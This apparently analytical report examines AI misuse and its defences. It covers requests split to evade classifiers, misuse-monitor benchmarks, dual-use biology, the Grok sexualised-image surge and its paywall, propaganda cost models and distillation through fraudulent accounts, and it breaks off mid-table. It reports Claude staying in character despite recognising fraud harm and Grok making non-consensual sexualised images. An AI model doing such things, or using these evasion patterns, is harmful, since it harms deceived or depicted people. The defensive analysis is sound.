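Abusers can hide what they are doing without cryptography. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb, according to press reports cited by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*.

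Anthropic's September 2026 report describes more organised cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but the safeguards were less consistent when the same person broke the work into smaller tasks. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to get around European trade controls through ordinary-looking requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers.

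The 2025 benchmark measured how hard such misuse is to detect. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues started with 4,800 machine-written questions and kept 50 in biology, plus some in computer security, that were too difficult for weak models and that well-protected models refused. The team then took requests that an attacker might send while working towards an answer to one of these questions and compared them with similar requests derived from questions that models answer freely.

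A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more dangerous than a harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A standard filter that checked one request at a time scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the divided requests. Training it on the same kinds of attack raised those scores to 0.89 and 0.76. When the filter checked a user's most suspicious requests together, its score on divided requests rose only to 0.79. A larger model gained much more from the added context, rising from 0.71 to 0.86. But false alarms rose sharply when the attacker also sent many ordinary requests.

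The researchers labelled a request harmful because of the project it came from, and many such requests are harmless in themselves. A human expert shown only one of them might do no better than the filter, so the score of 0.60 doesn't necessarily mean that the filter is poor at classifying text.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, got a larger improvement by changing what the detector looks for. Their system keeps a list of what the user has obtained from the model and compares it with expert-written lists of what particular kinds of attack require. It doesn't try to guess the user's intentions, since a stated purpose is easy to invent. On 336 test cases, the system found 75% of the misuse, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately.

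The test covered only phishing and one kind of improvised weapon, and it relied on the abuser keeping to a single account. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If half the test cases were innocent, the published figures imply that the system flagged about 3.6% of them. Among a million users, including 100 abusers, it would find 75 of the abusers and flag nearly 36,000 innocent people. That might be accurate enough for choosing which accounts to review, but not for banning people.

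An abuser may also divide the work among several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups related requests from different users and passes suspicious groups to a language model for a closer look. They tested it on simulated computer intrusions hidden among 100 times as many ordinary conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the intrusions, compared with 55% for one that judged each conversation alone, when both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of ordinary conversations. At a more sensitive setting it also caught them earlier. Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions, and the team repaired the faults this exposed.

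The improvement is useful, though the team says plainly that it doesn't solve the problem. The advantage shrinks as ordinary traffic grows, and on a real service abusers are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The false-alarm rate is also about 29 times the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's filter refused in January 2026. (The comparison is rough, because a conversation can contain many exchanges.)

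A detector with enough context can judge very well whether a conversation is harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 kinds of monitor on about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents. Monitors that judged what the agent was doing scored 0.95 on requests divided into parts, while a standard filter scored 0.60 in a different test, where it read single questions. The two tests differ in many ways, but much of the gap probably comes from seeing the agent's actions and the rest of the conversation.

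All 17 were poor at identifying when a divided task turned harmful. The benchmark gives credit only if the first warning comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. A warning on the opening message might interrupt innocent work, and a warning after the agent has sent off stolen data comes too late to help the victim.

### The same words for different purposes

More context doesn't help when the entire project could serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that a filter given only a piece of malicious code can't take into account who sent it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that commercial models blocked its staff's attempts to analyse material from a security incident, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines.

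Biology provides harder examples. The orthopoxvirus grant application that Opus 5 drafted came from a state-associated laboratory and described work with live viruses in high-containment facilities. Many of the roughly 200 genes in these viruses disable the immune system of the animal they infect. The applicant proposed to find out which genes shut down one immune defence, and to confirm that removing one of those genes weakens the virus in mice. Anthropic's classifiers let the work through because it emphasised weakening the virus, even though the same findings could be used to strengthen it.

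The warning signs were outside the grant application. The account had a randomly generated email address, had been created shortly before, and connected through proxies it shared with a group of banned accounts. But these signs pointed to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. They were good grounds for closing the account but gave very little information about the scientist who wanted the grant.

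The text was just as ambiguous in the two toxin projects that the classifier let through. The classifier is meant to stop novices seeking known weapons, and both researchers were experts working on new compounds. One, whose stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, compiled an atlas of venom molecules and built a system to optimise them. The atlas included starting points for molecules that relieve pain and for molecules that paralyse. The other redesigned several toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports deliberately vague. That looks suspicious, but a scientist with unpublished results might ask for the same thing. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where customers may be located.

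Even perfect knowledge of a user's intentions might not be enough to recognise harm. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A filter that judged them by their intentions would not have blocked them.

The dating-app network shows that the problem extends beyond experts. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas, roughly 94 per person. Users paid to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, hired to take video calls and make the rest seem genuine.

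The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor how the studio made its money was visible in any exchange. The same messages would have been acceptable in an app whose customers knew they were talking to a machine. The volume of messages wasn't proof of fraud either, since a popular companion app also sends millions. It was fraud because of the claim in the advertising, which Claude never saw.

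Anthropic also reports that in a small number of the exchanges it sampled, Claude's own reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character anyway. In some of these exchanges, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. This complicates the account above, because the text did occasionally contain clues to the harm.

For highly technical dual-use work, Anthropic concludes that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because the classifier can't reliably identify what the user intends. Anthropic therefore wants trusted access in advanced biology. The conclusion is convincing for the toxin projects, but it doesn't apply to all dangerous text, since almost nobody has a good reason to ask for some of it.

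### What a filter can do without certainty

Defenders of filtering can accept much of this, since even an imperfect filter slows attackers down and can worsen the answers they get. Glukhov and colleagues similarly note of their own argument that someone who wants to assemble a forbidden text from permitted parts has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, which a novice usually doesn't.

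The 2025 benchmark makes this less reassuring. Its simulated attackers were weak models that couldn't answer the questions themselves. When they asked GPT-5 directly, they got the right answer only 1.3% of the time, mostly because it refused. When they split each question into smaller requests, they got 50.6% right. GPT-5 still refused about half of the smaller requests, so its safeguards did reduce the help it gave. The questions were also multiple-choice, and choosing the right answer doesn't show that someone could carry out a procedure in a laboratory. But a downloadable model may now supply some of the planning that a novice lacks.

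Narrow rules are a better answer to the problem of identical text. A provider can block detailed help with known weapons and engineered pandemic viruses, while accepting that it can't judge most other biology from the text alone. The blocked chikungunya application in Anthropic's report partly supports this approach. But later documents from the same research described the changes to the virus in more reassuring terms, and Claude helped to edit them, so a narrow rule still depends on how people describe their work.

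Broader rules would catch more misuse, but they would also block more honest research. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), which shares authors with *LLM Censorship*, argues that blocking particular answers can't stop a person from working out their content, because knowledge is made of connected pieces with many uses. The paper accepts that a proper defence would make models less useful to harmless users.

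Reviewing requests together works best when a project has been split across them. Someone reading all of the Yemeni group's sessions would have seen a missile programme, and the Moscow manager's written briefings openly described the purchases as a way around trade controls. The venom project, however, would still have looked like a coherent programme of drug research.

### Measurements that would help settle the dispute

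To estimate how much of the problem better filters could solve, a provider could match requests from confirmed abusers with similar requests from vetted laboratories and security firms, remove the names, and ask experts to identify which came from abusers. If the experts did no better than chance, retraining a filter on the same text would be unlikely to help. The provider could then repeat the test with whole conversations, a month of history and finally the account holder's identity, to see how much each kind of evidence adds. Only providers have the data for this test, and their data would be biased because confirmed abusers are the ones who were recognisable enough to catch.

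Filters also need testing at false-alarm rates that a large service could tolerate. Pramod and colleagues allow monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which is reasonable for comparing designs but far too high for blocking customers. If the danger ratings of harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width, even a monitor with a score of 0.95 would catch only about 17% of the harmful ones when it flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. A monitor with a score of 0.86 would catch about 4%. Tests should also report how many warnings arrive before the damage is done.

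Finally, researchers could measure uplift directly by comparing what people achieve with a filtered model and what they achieve with a search engine and the best open-weight model. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* recommends testing whether the answers help someone work out dangerous information, even if no single answer contains it. If the filtered model added almost nothing for novices trying to make a known weapon, critics would have to accept that an imperfect filter was working. For the venom research, such a trial could show how much Claude helped, but not whether the result would be used as a painkiller or a poison.

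## Do added costs stop abusers or move them elsewhere?

A price or a ban doesn't require anyone to judge whether a venom project will produce a painkiller or a poison. It works only if the abuser minds the cost and has no better option. Someone who faces a new charge can give up, pay it, or move to another model. Giving up ends the abuse, but moving reduces it only to the extent that the other model is worse.

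There is little evidence on whether added costs stop abusers or move them elsewhere. The most careful economic treatment is a 2023 cost model of propaganda. An accidental experiment followed in January 2026, when the chatbot Grok's picture editing went behind a paywall during a scandal.

### What a ban costs a propagandist

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) examines how much money a language model would save someone who runs fake social media accounts, and how much of that saving the model's provider could cancel by banning accounts it catches misusing the model. The wages and token prices are out of date, so the relative costs matter more than the dollar figures.

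The wages come mostly from job advertisements and press reports about the Internet Research Agency (a Russian propaganda firm) and a similar outfit. They range from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, for 5 to 25 posts an hour. Musser drew values at random from these ranges thousands of times and got an average cost of $0.44 per human-written post.

With a model, the worker checks posts instead of writing them. Musser assumes that checking is between two and ten times as fast as writing, and that only a share of the model's outputs is usable. The cost of a usable post is then

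(cost of checking one output + cost of its tokens) / usable share

On average, each output costs about 9 cents to check and about 1 cent in tokens. If 75% of outputs are usable, each usable post costs between 13 and 14 cents, which saves the propagandist about 30 cents a post, or $3 million over ten million posts. Musser estimates from Twitter's own files that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each had linked accounts that had posted at least 15 million times in total by the end of 2021. Even a mediocre model can save money, since on average the savings start once a quarter of its outputs are usable.

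The provider responds by monitoring what accounts produce and banning those it catches. (This is the hybrid from the first section, since somebody or something has to judge the content first.) Musser assumes that a banned worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get going again under a new account, which costs $6.84 on average. Unusable outputs can also give the account away, so the cost of bans per usable post is

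detection chance per output × $6.84 / usable share

| Chance of detection per output | Average outputs before a ban | Ban cost per usable post | Compared with the $0.30 saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.009 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | $0.09 | 30% |
| 10% | 10 | $0.91 | 3 times as much |

When the chance of detection is below 0.1%, bans hardly affect the propagandist. At 10%, going back to writing by hand is cheaper in nearly all of Musser's simulations. Using the averages, the two methods cost the same at about 3.3%. In the full simulation, that point is 4%. Its 95% range is wide, from 0.9% to 12%, because wages and working speeds vary so much.

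A provider that needs to catch only one in 25 abusive outputs could set its detector to act on just the most blatant cases. But a political post written for a fake account may look exactly like one written for a real person, and then catching even one in 25 could be difficult.

Musser's model also favors the propagandist by assuming that banned accounts can be replaced indefinitely at the same price each. At a 4% detection rate, producing ten million usable posts would bring about 530,000 bans, and the staff would spend roughly 670,000 hours replacing accounts. A provider would surely notice some of the connections between that many banned customers. Making each new account more expensive helps a great deal. If every ban also cost the propagandist a $20 sign-up fee, the average penalty would be $26.84, and a detection chance of 0.8% would be enough to cancel the saving.

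### A downloadable model that is nearly as good

All of this assumes the propagandist's only alternative to the hosted model is paying people to write. Musser then adds a second alternative, an open-weight model, which has no accounts to ban. The propagandist would switch to it once bans cost more than the extra checking it requires because it is less reliable.

Suppose 75% of the hosted model's outputs are usable and the open model is 90% as good, so 67.5% of its outputs are. Producing and checking an output costs about 10 cents on either model, so a usable post costs about 13.5 cents on the hosted model and 15 cents on the open one. Bans can add at most 1.5 cents per post before the propagandist switches to the open model, or about $150,000 over ten million posts. Musser gives a cap of under $250,000 for any pair of models like this if more than half of each model's outputs are usable.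 Without the open model, bans could have cost the propagandist up to $3 million.

The propagandist switches to another model when the chance of detection reaches only about 0.2%. Improving monitoring beyond that point has no further effect, because the propagandist has already left. They now pay slightly more to generate the same posts elsewhere, but this looks like success to the original provider because the abuse has disappeared from its records.

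Later, the paper gives a higher cap of $740,000 for a case where 75% of the hosted model's outputs and 70% of the open model's are usable. That can't be right, because the two models are closer in quality in this case, so the cap should be lower. Musser's formula gives about $96,000. Even with the highest wages and slowest workers in the assumed ranges, it gives at most about $930,000, yet the paper's 95% range extends to $3 million. The $250,000 figure does agree with the formula.

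Open models have start-up costs, so switching from a monitored hosted model saves money only for large operations. In one of Musser's examples, a propagandist spends $600 adapting an open model to match a hosted one that detects abuse 0.1% of the time, and recovers the expense after about 130,000 outputs. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million saves money only above roughly 410 million outputs, so even states would have little reason to do it just for propaganda.

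### The same calculation at 2026 prices

Musser's prices included GPT-4 at $60 per million tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so by this comparison the price of frontier model output has fallen by only a third. With Fable 5.2, a 40-token post costs 0.16 cents to write, and a 500-token instruction adds 0.4 cents.

An operator may no longer need a person to check every post. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's September report used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or 117 a minute, day and night. At that rate, its staff could hardly have read them all before they were sent.

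A hypothetical propaganda operation with no human checkers would pay 0.56 cents per post instead of 44 cents, assuming all of Fable's posts were usable. If the only alternative were human writers, the provider would need to detect 6.3% of outputs to remove the incentive to use Fable, almost twice as many as before, because automation increases the saving.

Abusers are much easier to move to an open model if it costs the same per token and 90% of its posts are usable, with another program discarding the rest. The open model then costs only 0.06 cents more per usable post. A detection chance of about one in 11,000 would make the propagandist switch, and bans could add only about $6,200 to the total cost of ten million posts.

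This calculation measures quality only by the share of usable posts. Musser acknowledges that a better model may also write more convincing propaganda, which would give the propagandist a reason to put up with bans. The calculation also leaves out the cost of maintaining fake accounts on social networks, which can cost more than the text. Social networks can do more about those accounts than language model providers, who have little control over them.

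### What abuse earns

Unlike propaganda, fraud and theft have obvious revenue, which is often far larger than the cost of using the model. The personalised scam message in the first section cost 2.4 cents. A thief who takes $1,000 from each victim covers the cost of the tokens by fooling one person in about 42,000. Doubling the price raises the required success rate to one in 21,000, which would matter to a bulk operation with very poor results but not to a competent one.

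The dating apps are a useful test because the number of messages is known. Suppose each message used 2,000 input tokens, mostly earlier conversation, and 50 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, the studio would have paid about $42,000 for the two weeks, or $1.70 for each of the 25,000 people its personas talked to. It probably paid less, since its models were cheaper. Customers were paying to keep chatting, so an average of a couple of dollars each would have covered the bill. A steep price rise might have hurt the business, but it would have hurt an honest companion app just as much, because both have the same costs.

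Prices hardly matter to attackers who stand to steal the most. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that groups linked to North Korea stole $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, including $1.46 billion in a single theft. These thefts may not have involved a language model, but they show how much an attacker can gain. An intruder who spent the full $200,000 monthly allowance of Anthropic's highest standard tier on a $1.46 billion theft would have spent one dollar for every $7,300 stolen. At that scale, Herley's targeted attacker, who profits from one rich victim, can treat the price of tokens as negligible, and an abuser who uses stolen credentials doesn't pay it at all.

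### Grok's paywall

Most of the abusers in the Grok episode weren't running businesses. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

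On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in the New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the approximately 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. The tool classed 12,995 images as sexualised, about 65%, which scales up to 3,002,712. Of those 12,995 images, 101 appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338. Because the second estimate depends on so few images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere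 from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition was broad enough to include people in swimwear. As Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, the Center didn't look at what users had asked for, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. Conger and colleagues' narrower measure, sexualised images of women, gave a total of at least 1.8 million.

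X responded first with a price and then with a content rule. On 9 January (late on the 8th in some accounts), it restricted the feature to paying subscribers. The feature had previously been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and Geo News (2026) put the cheapest subscription at $8 a month. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok undressing real people, Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

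The Center's sample ends just as the paywall begins, so it measures only the surge in images before it. Three other sources cover parts of what followed. Wired's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) published hourly counts of sexualised images from before and after the paywall began, compiled by Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, reports how many images showed people in minimal clothing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examines public conversations with Grok from later in the winter.

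| Dates | Rules on X | Measure | Result | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | Free, with daily limits | Images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% | AI Forensics |
| 7 January | Free, with daily limits | Sexualised images an hour | Over 7,700 | Oh, in Wired |
| Just after 9 January | Subscribers only | Sexualised images an hour | Over 1,500 | Oh, in Wired |
| 13 to 14 January | Subscribers only, content rule announced on the 14th | Images showing people in minimal clothing | Under 10% | AI Forensics |
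| 19 February to 27 March | Subscribers only, with the content rule | Image conversations in which Grok granted an explicit request for an intimate image | About 3% | Fontana and colleagues |

Oh's two figures come closest to measuring the paywall alone, and they show a fall of about 80%. The paywall may have shut out people who weren't willing to pay without deterring existing subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If every subscriber had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, output would have fallen from 7,700 images an hour to about 1,700, which is very close to what happened.

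A subscription is a cost per account, so a person who makes a hundred images in a month pays 8 cents for each. Geo News reported that in-app purchases on X had risen 18% by Thursday 8 January, and took the increase as a sign of demand for the restricted feature. But the restriction began only late that day, so most of the increase must have come before it.

Another of Oh's measurements is harder to explain. In an earlier 24-hour count, reported by Fortune (2026), Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, about 85% of its output. After the paywall, the share was about 60%. These figures imply that Grok's other images fell only from about 1,200 an hour to 1,000, although the paywall applied to them too. Perhaps people who wanted to undress strangers were less willing to pay than other users, or didn't want their bank details attached to the request. Or perhaps the counts aren't comparable,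 because they were taken on different days in an unusual week.

### Why the episode doesn't isolate the price

The paywall did not cover Grok's separate app, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that any X user could still make images through easy workarounds. Oh counted only public posts, so users who moved to the app would have looked as if they had stopped. The real fall in images was therefore probably smaller than 80%.

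Some of the fall might have come without a paywall, because Musk's posts had helped start the craze and crazes fade. Meanwhile, news coverage pushed the numbers up by spreading word of what the feature could do.

Users and the company also faced the threat of punishment. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. The next day Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, while Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether. Musk's warning can't have had much effect by itself, since Oh's count of 7,700 an hour came four days after it.

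Payment also leaves a record, so someone who would spend $8 anonymously may not want to spend it under their own name. The counts don't show whether the price or the fear of being identified deterred people. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, acknowledged that the paywall might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and make offenders easier to trace, but called it "the monetisation of abuse". As that objection suggests, the provider earns money from whatever abuse continues.

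The effect of the content rule is also hard to isolate. AI Forensics found that images of people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13 or 14 January, so most of the fall happened before X announced the rule or just as it did. The group suspects that X had already introduced some safeguards. A filter is the most likely explanation for much of the later fall, because the price didn't change between 9 and 14 January and Oh had found 60% of Grok's images harmful just after the paywall. However, Oh's definition of harmful differed from AI Forensics' measure of clothing.

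Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two changes either, because all their data come from after both. They collected about two million public conversations and looked at the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or about 3%. This doesn't show that abuse fell from the Center's 65%, because the Center counted any image of a person in swimwear, whereas this study required an explicit request and an image that complied with it.

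The study gives some evidence about who remains once a service charges for access. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of them, and the nine most active users for a fifth. Those nine made about 34 images each in the sample. At $8 a month over the five weeks, they paid less than 30 cents an image, and the true figure must be lower because the sample contains only some of their images. A higher subscription price would bother them less than almost any other user. Banning those nine would have removed a fifth of the cases in the sample.

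### Did Grok's users go elsewhere?

Abusers who left Grok could turn to websites that undress people in photographs. These sites existed long before Grok, but far fewer people used them. Oh found that the five leading sites produced 79 new images an hour, while Grok was producing 6,700. If people who wanted such images had always been willing to go to some trouble for them, those sites should have been much busier before Grok.

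Fontana and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps involved. People making sexualised fakes used to have to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere. Grok reduced this to one public reply. Most of January's abuse therefore seems to have happened because it was free and took ten seconds, and a small obstacle may stop that sort of abuse without moving it elsewhere.

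Oh's comparison after the paywall is consistent with this. Grok was then producing 20 times as many images as the five sites combined, which implies about 75 images an hour for the sites, so there is no sign that many users moved to them. But Oh may have reused the earlier count for the sites, and nobody seems to have tracked individual users across services.

A content filter on one product can move abuse to another, just as a paywall can. Some abusers could certainly have moved within Musk's own products, since Conger and colleagues reported that the January restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website. After X announced those restrictions, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok's public account no longer produced as many such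 images, but the private chatbot still made sexualised pictures of people even after the reporters said that the subjects hadn't consented. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described explicit fakes of celebrities and a politician among the public creations made with Grok's image generator.

Committed users seem harder to discourage by any means. Fontana and colleagues cite a study which found that a new American law against such images did not suppress activity on three forums devoted to making them. People who joined these forums had already accepted more trouble than an $8 charge would add.

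### How far behind the alternatives are

For text and code, an abuser's alternative is increasingly a model that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap seems to be wider in computer security. In mid-October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By that estimate, an intruder could then download a model that was, on average, roughly as capable in this area as the best closed models had been around the start of April.

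The open model is now as good as the hosted model was a few months ago, rather than permanently 90% as good, as in Musser's analysis. A model that old is good enough to write a scam email or a propaganda post, so refusals and surcharges on the newest model don't deny the abuser anything important for those tasks. The gap matters for tasks that only the newest models can do.

An abuser who downloads a large model still has to pay to run it. Musser allowed for up to 2.4 cents per output on the propagandist's own machines, ten times the hosted price for GPT-4. An abuser can instead rent access from a company that hosts open-weight models, but that company can also charge users, filter content and ban accounts if it chooses.

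Attackers can use more than one model. In October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described an intruder stealing data from South Korean financial institutions. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect used both ARTEX, a Chinese-made AI agent for testing computer security, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) also links DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 to the attacks.

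The combination is more informative than any single item on the list. If Anthropic had banned the intruder in September, or made Claude twice as expensive, the intruder could have switched to one of several other models. If Claude had refused some of the requests, the intruder could have tried the same ones on DeepSeek. The case doesn't show that the intruder switched models for either reason, since an attacker might use several because each is good at something. The presence of Claude Code also doesn't show how much of the intrusion Claude carried out.

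Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reported that a senior figure at CrowdStrike drew a different lesson, that the AI supplied the tools but poor security let the intruder in. Better security at the banks raises the cost of an attack whichever model the attacker uses. No model provider can do that through its prices or filters.

### Does substitution weaken filters as much as prices?

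When an open model does the job equally well, abusers can switch to it without losing anything, so neither filtering nor added costs will stop them. Filtering still costs honest customers less.

A low price has one advantage over a refusal. An abuser who pays stays on the provider's system, where reviewers may eventually notice a pattern and trace the people involved. An abuser who is refused may take the work to a competitor, as the platform behind the blocked chikungunya application did, and Anthropic can't see what happens there.

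Filtering and raising costs have different effects when the hosted model is clearly better than the open ones. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of stealing $1 million with the newest hosted model and a 6% chance with the best open one. Using the hosted model then raises the intruder's expected gain by $40,000. If the attack uses 100 million output tokens, they would cost $4,000 on Fable 5.2. The provider would have to raise its price elevenfold for all users before the intruder switched to the open model.

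A filter that the intruder can't get around forces the same switch without a change in price, and the expected theft falls from $100,000 to $60,000. The intruder can't pay the provider to lift the refusal, but can look for a way around it. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's January 2026 system without fully breaking it. At $50 an hour, that work would cost about $87,000, more than twice what the intruder would gain by staying.

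The comparison makes the filter look somewhat better than it is. Those tests concerned weapons rather than computer intrusion, and an intruder can get useful help without defeating every part of a filter. Someone who finds a reliable jailbreak can also use it in many attacks or sell it, which makes the cost per attack small, whereas an attacker facing a price has to pay it every time.

Even so, prices work worst against lucrative crime. The propagandist who saves a fraction of a cent by using the hosted model will move to the alternative over a trivial charge, while the thief who gains $40,000 will pay a large one. A moderate price both changes behaviour and reduces the harm abusers can do only when the hosted model is worth slightly more to them than the alternative.

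A provider can also filter narrowly, refusing only the tasks on which its model is well ahead of any downloadable model. Zhipu's decision to stop copying cyber skills from Fable and turn to models with weaker safeguards suggests that this can work for a particular ability, at least until another provider offers the same thing. A charge per token, by contrast, applies equally to harmful and harmless requests. The provider could put its most dangerous abilities in a separate, more expensive model, but a rich abuser could still buy access to them.

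If Epoch's estimate holds, a hosted model's lead in finding software flaws lasts about half a year. A filter that keeps intruders from using the model during that time, combined with trusted access for defenders, gives the defenders a head start on finding and repairing the flaws. A high price would give the same head start to anyone who could pay, including the people planning the thefts.

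## Can accounts be made hard to replace?

The people planning the thefts may not have to pay, because use of a stolen access key is billed to the key's owner. If the provider bans one account, an intruder may have another ready. Rate limits, bans and reputation all apply to individual accounts, so they do little against someone who can replace accounts cheaply. Douceur's proof explains why one person can pose as many on an open network, but not what this costs in practice. The best-documented case of this is the covert copying of Claude by Chinese AI companies.

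### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax obtained over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

Alibaba's campaign was larger. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its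 traffic to a second pool.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 771,000 | 273 | 2,823 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

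Even on Alibaba's peak day, each account had only about 36 exchanges an hour. A busy programmer using a coding agent might match that rate, so a rate limit strict enough to stop the copying would have stopped the programmer too. If each exchange used 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, and the accounts had limits like those on Fable 5.2's lowest standard tier, one account's output for the whole day would have been what its limit allowed in 17 minutes.

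All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns as an argument for restricting chip exports to China. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.)

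*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September China's commerce ministry called similar American government claims groundless and said distillation was common practice throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, but it objects to the false identities and the lack of permission.

Some Chinese officials seem to have taken seriously the allegation in Anthropic's report that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their own customers' requests, including sensitive data, to Claude. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites unnamed people who say China's internet regulator is investigating. However, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's larger campaign is not the focus. An investigation into leaked data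 makes it somewhat more credible that the traffic existed, but it doesn't confirm the number of exchanges or accounts.

### What a new account adds to each exchange

A copier, like the propagandist in the previous section, spreads the cost of each new account over the exchanges made with it before it is banned. The table shows how much this adds to each exchange at several assumed account prices. The last column assumes the account runs until it reaches the $500 monthly spending cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. The invented exchange above costs 8.8 cents in tokens at Fable 5.2's prices, so the account reaches the cap after about 5,700 exchanges.

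| Price of an account | 667 exchanges | 1,152 exchanges | 5,700 exchanges |
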